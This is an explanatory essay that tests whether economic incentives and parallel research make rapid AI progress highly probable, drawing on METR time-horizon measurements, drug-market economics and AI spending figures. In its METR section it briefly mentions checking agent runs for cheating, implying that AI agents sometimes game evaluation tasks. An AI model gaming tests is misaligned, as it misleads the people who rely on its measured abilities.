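# Do economic incentives and distributed research make rapid AI progress highly probable?

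## The argument and the parts it is built from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that normally require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. These systems have improved quickly since about 2010, and people who follow the field disagree about how long that can continue. One common argument for expecting further rapid progress starts from economics. Whoever builds a better AI system stands to earn a great deal, so companies and investors keep funding attempts to build one. The money supports many research groups, which work at the same time on more and faster chips, better training data and better methods. When progress in one of these areas stalls, advances in the others can still improve AI systems. The argument's conclusion is that fast progress will very probably continue.

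Supporters usually give the argument in about that many words. Written out so that a reader can test each step, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Large expected gains keep money and talent flowing into AI.
2. The money and talent become more computing power, more data and more research by many separate groups.
3. Progress on one of these inputs can carry AI forward when another stalls.
4. Stalls are mostly independent: whatever stops one line of work usually leaves the others alone.
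5. Total effort grows fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of further improvement.

Conclusion: rapid AI progress is highly probable.

The wording of the argument is a reconstruction. None of the works discussed below contains all five premises, and two of the best known argue for a weaker conclusion.

Premises 1 and 2 link expected profit to actual work in laboratories and data centres. On their own, they establish only that people will try hard. Premises 3 and 4 are about resilience, and the argument needs both. Better algorithms might make up for a shortage of chips, but they would help little if whatever caused the shortage, such as a financial crash, also emptied the research budget. Premise 5 is needed because a field with steady funding and many healthy lines of work can still slow down if each improvement costs several times as much as the one before.

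### Compute, data and algorithms

Computer scientists have long divided their subject into three inputs. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names all three: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." In machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, engineers give a system examples instead of writing down the rules it should follow. Training then adjusts the system until it reproduces the patterns in those examples.

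Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. In the TIME article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) compares the compute used to train two systems. The Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 network of 1,000 artificial neurons, took about 700,000 operations to learn whether a card was marked on the left or the right. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros), about 30 billion billion times as many. With more compute, a system can process more examples and represent the relations among them in finer detail.

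Data is the material a system learns from. A language model learns from text that "run" is a likely word after "home", and more text gives it more sentences about baseball to learn this from. The Perceptron learned from six examples. LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, got 67 percent of its text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and 4.5 percent each from Wikipedia and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

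Algorithms are the procedures that turn compute and data into ability. The standard example of an algorithmic change is the move from LSTMs, networks that read a passage one word at a time, to the Transformer, a 2017 design that relates all the words to one another at once.

Any actual model combines the three inputs. For GPT-3, a forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed a network with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word. Then they trained it for days on high-performance computers. According to CSET, 88 percent of readers took some of the resulting text for human work. Nobody could have built GPT-3 without all three inputs. This is compatible with premise 3, which is that faster growth in one input can compensate for slower growth in another.

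### Software progress and effective compute

Researchers can count compute fairly easily, but they have to measure improvements in method indirectly, by the compute saved. Software progress is improvement in algorithms and data that lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho explains the idea in the research group's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One of his examples is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training compute, although BERT had to be trained first.

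Many researchers call software progress "algorithmic progress". Ho has used that name too, but now thinks it is probably a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data, such as filtered web text, artificially generated examples, and material chosen to match the tasks developers care about. Data quality therefore counts as part of software progress, while data quantity is one of the three inputs.

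Effective compute combines the two kinds of gain in a single number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software progress.

Suppose a laboratory trains one model this year and buys 4 times as much compute for next year's. Its researchers also find methods that reach any given ability with a third of the compute, an efficiency gain of 3. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so next year's model should be about as capable as one trained with this year's methods on 12 times the compute. A threefold efficiency gain in one year is realistic, since Ho's best guess for the actual yearly gain is about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

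The multiplication helps explain why premise 3 comes naturally to people who think in these terms. If the laboratory could buy no extra chips, a twelvefold efficiency gain would, on paper, have the same result. But the formula makes the simplifying assumption that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Ho cites experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> training operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Where savings grow with scale like this, some of what researchers record as software progress results from buying more compute.

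### Where the argument comes from

Much of the reasoning in the TIME article comes from Jaime Sevilla, co-founder and now chief executive of Epoch AI. He says that for decades compute became cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, while researchers cared more about new techniques than about the size of their training runs. Around 2010, in his account, they realised that larger models kept improving enough to justify the extra compute, contrary to the common view at the time, and developers began to spend heavily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. By 2023 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had each raised billions from investors and formed a partnership with a far richer company, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Google. Larger budgets and cheaper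 chips multiply each other's effect on the amount of compute available for training. This account makes up most of premises 1 and 2.

Sevilla also gives a concrete version of premise 3. Epoch had forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, but he did not expect the shortage to stop progress. Epoch had estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, and that more than three quarters of past algorithmic progress had gone into making up for scarce compute. If data became the scarce input, researchers could put more of that effort into using less data. Sevilla thought they would find plenty of easy improvements, since a lack of data had never held the field back and few people had had reason to look for them.

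The article's forecast is more modest than its title. Henshall reports that Sevilla and other experts expect breakneck progress "for at least the next few years". Sevilla also expects the growth of compute to slow at some point, when more compute improves performance too little to justify further spending. After that, only falling chip prices will increase the amount of compute used. The article does not discuss whether several inputs might stall for the same reason, which is the subject of premise 4.

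AI companies reason similarly. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* lists training data, computation and improved algorithms as the three main ingredients of predictable improvement in AI. In the mid-2010s, some of the company's founders noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter. They also calculated that the compute used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year, doubling about seven times as fast as Moore's law predicts.

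The idea that having several possible routes to superintelligence makes its arrival more likely goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The researcher Katja Grace summarised the book in weekly instalments for an online reading group, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) lists his five routes: artificial intelligence, the detailed copying of a human brain in software, biological enhancement of human thinking, brain-computer interfaces, and better-organised networks of people and machines. Her next instalment, *SRG 4*, states that because there are many possible paths, we can be more confident of getting there eventually. Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to succeed, and he considered the path through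 AI less clear than the path through brain copying, and possibly discontinuous.

Bostrom's five routes are alternatives, so any one of them might reach the goal even if people abandoned the other four. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to rival laboratories, since one may succeed where another fails. It applies less directly to compute, data and algorithms, because every model uses all three. Applying it to these inputs therefore requires premise 3, that more of one input can substitute for another.

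In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined the argument that machines more intelligent than humans would design machines more intelligent still. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise, and defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow on purpose. If a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, then "absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence" would be almost trivially true.

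The argument rests on a general principle that someone who can do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters, the conditions that would prevent this, are therefore either motivational or situational. Motivational defeaters arise when people, or the machines that come after them, lose the wish to go on, or when somebody blocks the work by legal, financial or military means. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances such as a global war, a technological accident or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely, although he found it far from obvious that any would occur. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build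 it first.

Chalmers classed diminishing returns as a structural obstacle rather than a defeater, because they bear on whether the capacity for further improvement exists. In his illustration, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above the starting point. He called this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but held that real gains in intelligence would more likely lead to larger gains than to smaller ones. The condition "absent defeaters" therefore does not cover the failure of premise 5, which a supporter has to defend separately.

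Neither philosopher was arguing about the next few years. Chalmers stipulated that "before long" meant within centuries. He said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put its probability before 2100 at more than one half. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that he had no strong opinion on how long it would take, and that it could happen much sooner or very much later than 2050. He also explicitly assumed continued scientific and technological progress, which is the conclusion that the argument about incentives is meant to support.

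The claim that AI will eventually reach human level is weaker than the claim that it will progress rapidly. If AI research stood still from 2027 to 2057 and then reached human level, that would be consistent with what both men wrote, but any prediction of rapid progress over those thirty years would be wrong. Having many possible routes to human-level AI can support confidence that someone will eventually succeed without supporting any particular rate of progress, including today's fast one.

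### Which premises the objections attack

Each of the five premises has its critics, though many of them made their point in a debate about something else.

Chalmers's motivational defeaters challenge premise 1, the claim that money and talent will keep flowing. Sevilla supports the argument but also challenges this premise by describing a point at which larger models no longer repay their cost.

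Doubts about whether money becomes progress (premise 2) arose early in discussion of Bostrom's book. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) notes that Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that a technology's funding is strongly related to its later rate of progress. A newer doubt is about the number of researchers. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might hit a limit set by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and combined.

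The economist Robin Hanson's objection to Bostrom, which Brundage also describes, is that innovation happens in so many places that no single project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. This does not count against the argument here, because the whole field could still progress quickly, and premise 2 relies on the same dispersal of research.

Premise 3 holds that one input can carry AI forward while another stalls. The main objection is that the inputs need one another. CSET gave a partial version of this objection in an older report. It forecast that the preceding decade's growth in computing could not last, and judged that better hardware and algorithms, though promising, were unlikely to offset the slowdown fully.

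A reader of *SRG 4* argued against independence (premise 4) in a comment on Bostrom's routes: "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The situational defeaters on Chalmers's list raise the same difficulty for compute, data and algorithms, since a war or a shortage of money could affect more than one of them.

One objection to premise 5, that research effort grows faster than difficulty, is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as the main obstacle to runaway software progress and weighs it against the growth of research effort, and its result favours continued acceleration. Brundage quotes a more pessimistic suggestion from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that exponentially growing complexity might one day present AI research with a kind of wall, which human intelligence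 may also face.

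## What counts as rapid progress and as highly probable

People could agree on how fast AI had improved and still disagree about whether the argument's conclusion had come true. Suppose the length of task that AI models can manage doubles once a year between now and the end of 2029. A supporter of the argument could call that rapid because it is twice the pace of Moore's law, while a critic could call it a sharp slowdown because task length doubled about every 3.6 months in 2026.

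The period and the probability are just as vague. The experts in Henshall's article meant the next few years, while Chalmers meant centuries. "Very probably" might mean 60 percent to someone deciding whether to prepare for rapid progress, and 99 percent to someone betting a pension on it. Unless people specify a speed, a period and a probability, they could cite almost any outcome in the coming years for or against the argument.

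### Ability, cost, work and economic effect

People who say AI is progressing may mean that models score higher on tests, or that a given score costs less to reach. They may also mean that AI systems finish more real work to a standard an employer or client accepts, or that output, wages and productivity change as a result.

AI models' scores on reasoning tests rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a very hard test of reasoning across many disciplines, and the best model at the time scored 8 percent. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 74.2 percent, though with tools. The ARC Prize Foundation launched another reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Humans could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent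 with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to real work. It measures how often AI agents given paid freelance projects produce results at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

Costs have fallen too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score drops about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. But costs could keep falling without any rise in ability, because engineers could make existing models cheaper to run even if every laboratory stopped building stronger ones.

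Models with similar scores on ability tests can also differ in how well they do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. Fable and Astra have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and they roughly tie. On Epoch's real tasks, which people graded by hand, Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

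More work does not necessarily bring a matching gain in results, either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own staff, found that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments with the help of AI agents. OpenAI still expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind those counts, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Economic effects are even further removed from the work, since they also depend on whole companies and markets.

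### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models' ability in working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the answer. METR then has an AI agent attempt every task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length:

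log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in minutes. The number α reflects how able the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. A model with α = 7 and β = 1 has a horizon of 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. It would succeed on about 73 percent of tasks half that long and 27 percent of tasks twice that long. Its horizon at 80 percent success would be about 49 minutes.

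A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. An employee who already knew the code would often need less time, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert takes.

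### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found about the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. Horizons doubled faster among recent models, every 131 days for those released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

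By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that, on new tasks with checkable answers, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026.

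The models did worse on work in the same update that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the exercises. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

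One likely reason for the recent acceleration is that laboratories now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels.

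### Doubts about the measurement

METR's method depends on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let difficulty vary freely with human time, whereas METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but it predicted almost nothing between 2 and 30 minutes, because a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

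This weakens the reading of each doubling as an equal step in ability, but casts much less doubt on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and when they estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled results almost matched METR's. They warn instead about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time beyond about a day. If difficulty levels off, horizons could jump with little real improvement, and if it rises more steeply, they could stall while models keep getting better.

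The human times are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and used estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

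The horizon levels should be less certain than the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind, which nobody outside METR can test for without more data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be underestimated.

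The method of analysis also affects estimates more as models approach the limit of the hardest tasks in a set. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while those for earlier models changed less.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any attempt to measure the speed of AI progress. To say that AI is accelerating or slowing, he argues, one needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. AI ability has no such scale. A test can rank two models but cannot show how much better one is, and a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in ability. Lewis is right about ability in general, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example of the problem. A claim about time horizons avoids part of it, because hours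 are a real unit and a doubling of hours is a definite event. But such a claim covers only a certain kind of task, so a reader who wants to know about ability in general has to make a further inference.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks charts like METR's badly misrepresent real work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, he finds, the horizons expected from the charts are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When he uses the best model available on 1 September 2026 instead of the companies' own models, the expected horizon is 26.7 hours and the ratios rise to 133 and 177. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

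The long horizons in these ratios are extrapolations that convert scores on Epoch's index into task lengths, not METR measurements, so any error in the conversion carries into the ratios. Naam also uses horizons at 80 percent success, where METR's method is weakest. METR noted in January 2026 that its curve does not fit the 80 percent point separately from the 50 percent point. Jonas Moss estimated in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that the 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

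OpenAI's side of the comparison holds up better. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's success rates on research tasks that staff handed to agents, without human help along the way:

| Length of task for a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two October figures, crosses 80 percent at about 16 minutes, not far from the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. He takes the Google ratio from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and that ratio still needs the same check.

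The same curve crosses 50 percent at a little over two hours. That is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports for the best public models, a large gap but far smaller than Naam's headline ratios. The same fit to the March figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling time of roughly five months. The 80 percent horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam's claim that real work improves much more slowly than the charts suggest therefore fits OpenAI's data at 80 percent reliability but not at 50 percent. These estimates are rough because each month's curve is fitted to only two points. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and staff may simply have learned which jobs to hand over.

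Part of the gap comes from the tasks. Benchmarks favour problems with a definite right answer, as Naam says, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Agents' performance on real work also varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single average would not show this difference. Naam's comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less detailed data and whose models may be ahead.

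### The proposition to test

The argument's conclusion can now take a form that events could refute:

> There is at least a 90 percent chance that the time horizon of the best public AI models will double at least once every seven months, on average, through the end of 2029.

The horizon here is METR's, measured at 50 percent success on software and research tasks with checkable answers. It suits the purpose because its record goes back to 2019, METR keeps measuring it, and reanalysis has hardly changed the doubling time, which is the part the proposition uses. The doubling time averaged seven months from 2019 to 2025, when many people came to think of AI progress as fast. The end of 2029 is far enough away for a shortage of chips, data or money to take effect, and close enough for evidence from 2026 to be relevant.

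The 90 percent threshold comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for probabilities of 90 percent or more. An argument with five premises has difficulty meeting it. If the conclusion needed all five, and they were independent, 90 percent confidence in each would give only 59 percent confidence in the whole. To reach 90 percent overall, each premise would have to be about 98 percent certain. Rapid progress could still happen if one of the premises were false, but not for the reasons the argument gives. Somebody who puts the probability at 70 percent rejects the claim that rapid progress is highly probable, but may still have good reason to plan for it.

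The proposition sets a lenient standard for speed. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every seven months leads to about 1,050 hours by the end of 2029, or half a year of full-time work. At the 2026 pace of a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would be about 33,500 hours, or some 17 years of work. Progress could therefore slow to about half its present speed and still count as rapid. Because the test uses an average, models could even reach 1,050 hours by the middle of 2028 at the 2026 pace, make no progress for the next eighteen months, and still qualify. The past trend does not settle which course progress will take. Moss fitted four different curves to METR's data equally well, and they gave very different forecasts.

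The proposition could be true even if models remained poor at choosing research directions, or if their reliability on real work hardly improved, as happened at OpenAI between March and October. Falling prices and many more uses for existing models would not be enough to make it true. The proposition also excludes systems that laboratories have not released, including any they use to speed up their own research.

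The result will also be hard to measure. To time people on a 1,000-hour task, METR would have to pay several professionals for six months each, and Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the method can easily go beyond the roughly 30 hours it covers now. Any verdict in 2029 will probably depend on experts' estimates of how long such tasks take, as most of METR's figures for long tasks already did in January 2026.

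## Whether economic incentives produce technical progress

For time horizons to keep doubling every seven months until the end of 2029, somebody has to pay for a great deal of research. According to premises 1 and 2 of the argument, people and firms will pay for it because they hope to profit. An incentive here is the private gain that a person or firm expects from making an advance, which can be far smaller than the benefit to everyone else. For example, a malaria drug would save many lives, but drug companies have long neglected the disease because most people who catch it can pay very little.

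### From expected profit to a solved problem

Several things have to happen before an expected gain leads to technical progress. Investors must believe they will collect the gain. Firms must turn the investors' money into chips and staff, which they may fail to do if both are scarce and the money only raises prices and wages. The staff must then work on the advance rather than on something easier to sell. Finally, they must solve the problem, which no amount of money guarantees.

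The economists Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, put most of this chain into a small model of the drug industry. The firm with the best drug for a condition earns a yearly profit π until a rival finds a better one. A dollar of research produces δ advances on average, so δ is high when the problem is easy. Firms keep adding research until the expected gain only just covers its cost. In simplified notation, the number of advances per year is then

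*n* = δπ − *r*

where *r* is the interest rate. If the right side is negative, nobody does any research.

Suppose the best product earns $20 billion a year, an advance costs an average of $10 billion in research, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Then the rate of advances, *n*, is 20/10 − 0.1, or 1.9 a year. If the problem is ten times as hard, so that an advance costs $100 billion, the rate falls to 0.1 a year, or one advance per decade. At $200 billion per advance, firms stop trying, even though the best product would still earn $20 billion a year. We can therefore infer little about the speed of progress from the size of the reward unless we also know how hard the problem is.

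### Larger markets and new drugs

Economists have studied medicines more closely than most products, partly because regulators keep a dated list of new ones. The main difficulty is separating cause from effect, because a large market attracts research, but a good new drug also creates a large market.

Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population, which drug companies do not control. They sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated the share of its income that each age group spent on each category. They held those shares fixed and let only the size and income of the age groups change. As the baby boomers grew older, the potential market for drugs used in middle age expanded and the market for young people's drugs shrank. Approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1970 and 2000 followed the same pattern. When a category's potential market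 was 1 percent larger, about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs entered it.

That figure sounds implausibly high, but it is based on potential market size. In another data set, a 1 percent rise in potential market size went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual use. After adjusting for this, the number of new drugs grows roughly in proportion to the market, as the model predicts. Companies also seem to have responded to demand they expected one or two decades later, since research on a drug starts 10 to 15 years before approval, yet approvals tracked the market at the time of approval or five years afterward.

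Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues later found a much weaker effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014, final version 2015). They used worldwide sales from 1997 to 2007 instead of American demographics alone. To isolate market growth that new drugs had not caused, they predicted each market's size from national income and the number of deaths from the diseases concerned. A market 10 percent larger brought only about 2.3 percent more new drugs. The industry needed about $2.5 billion of extra revenue for each additional drug.

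The two estimates are far apart. If new drugs grow in proportion to the market, doubling the market doubles them. By Dubois and colleagues' estimate, doubling the market adds about 17 percent, and doubling the number of new drugs takes a market about 20 times as large. Most other estimates they review are near half of a proportional response, so theirs is low and Acemoglu and Linn's is high. They suggest that the response may be weak because more entrants compete profits away or because companies develop the easiest treatments first. Hardly anyone in this literature doubts that larger markets bring more drugs, but estimates of the size of the effect differ by a factor of about four.

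Economic incentives may increase research effort more than they increase results. Dubois and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Part D, which has subsidised prescriptions for elderly and disabled Americans since 2006. The study found that a 1 percent larger market led to 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the share of trials ending in a useful drug may fall as the number of trials grows.

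The response also depends on who is paying. In *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern (2021) found no extra research after American states extended Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They think the reason may be that Medicaid pays drug companies little, so even millions of new patients add little profit.

The effect of incentives also depends on the kind of research. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined policies that made vaccines more profitable, such as the 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all American infants against hepatitis B. Clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold. An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, detected an increase only in clinical trials, where companies bring existing technology to market, and not at earlier stages of research.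 *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) followed biomedical research for a decade after Medicare Part D and found no causal effect of market size, apart from limited signs of a response among company scientists doing applied work.

The drug evidence therefore supports premise 1 fairly well for development, the expensive final work on ideas that already exist. It gives much less support to the claim that profit produces the ideas. How much this matters for AI depends on how far the field can go on current methods, and on whether the companies that sell AI also do the basic research. So far they often have; for example, Google employees invented the Transformer, which nearly all language models still use.

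### Cheaper weapons in wartime

Demand can also make existing products cheaper. For many goods, unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, but here too low prices may be causing the sales. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) separated the effect of production on cost from the effect of price on sales by studying American arms production in the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered aircraft and trucks because of events at the front, not because prices had dropped. Orders also rose, levelled off and fell, so the researchers could distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of time.

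In May 1943, for example, Ford began making an armoured car. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September and had collapsed by the following spring, while the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across 152 monthly records of ships, aircraft and vehicles, each doubling of cumulative output cut labour per unit by about 14 percent, on top of a steady improvement over time. In a broader set of more than 500 products, a doubling cut total unit cost by only about 4 percent.

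Lafond and colleagues then estimated how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The time trend accounted for 33 percent of the decline in labour per unit, 60 percent of the decline in unit costs and, in a third set of data, 54 percent of the decline in contract prices. So roughly half of the progress did not depend on demand. Products differed widely, and some hardly got cheaper with experience.

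This study of wartime factories is good evidence that heavy buying will make chips and data centres cheaper to produce. It is weaker evidence that heavy buying will lead to more capable models, because the factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs and the study did not measure research.

### The money in AI

The sums now going into AI are far larger than those in any of these studies. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports an October forecast by the market research firm TrendForce for nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce put their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) at $957 billion in 2026, slightly more than double the 2025 figure. It expected them to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

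Part of the increase comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped grows by almost 36 percent. The average server would cost about 41 percent more. Some of the difference is because the machines are more powerful, but TrendForce also points to memory shortages and suppliers who want payment in advance.

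Even so, most of the money has gone into computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A smaller share of that computing power goes into research. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, the handful of companies building the most capable models. Much of the trillion dollars pays for running existing models and for other companies' projects, so the total overstates the resources behind the next advance.

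The frontier companies' spending is a better guide. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Their sales have also grown quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10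 Billion in Third Quarter*.

OpenAI's growth then appears to have stopped, at least for a while. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal projections. This conflicts with the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which put annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion in late September. The lower figure fits better with a $10 billion quarter, which is an average annual rate of $40 billion. The higher figure may include contracts that customers had signed but not yet started paying for.

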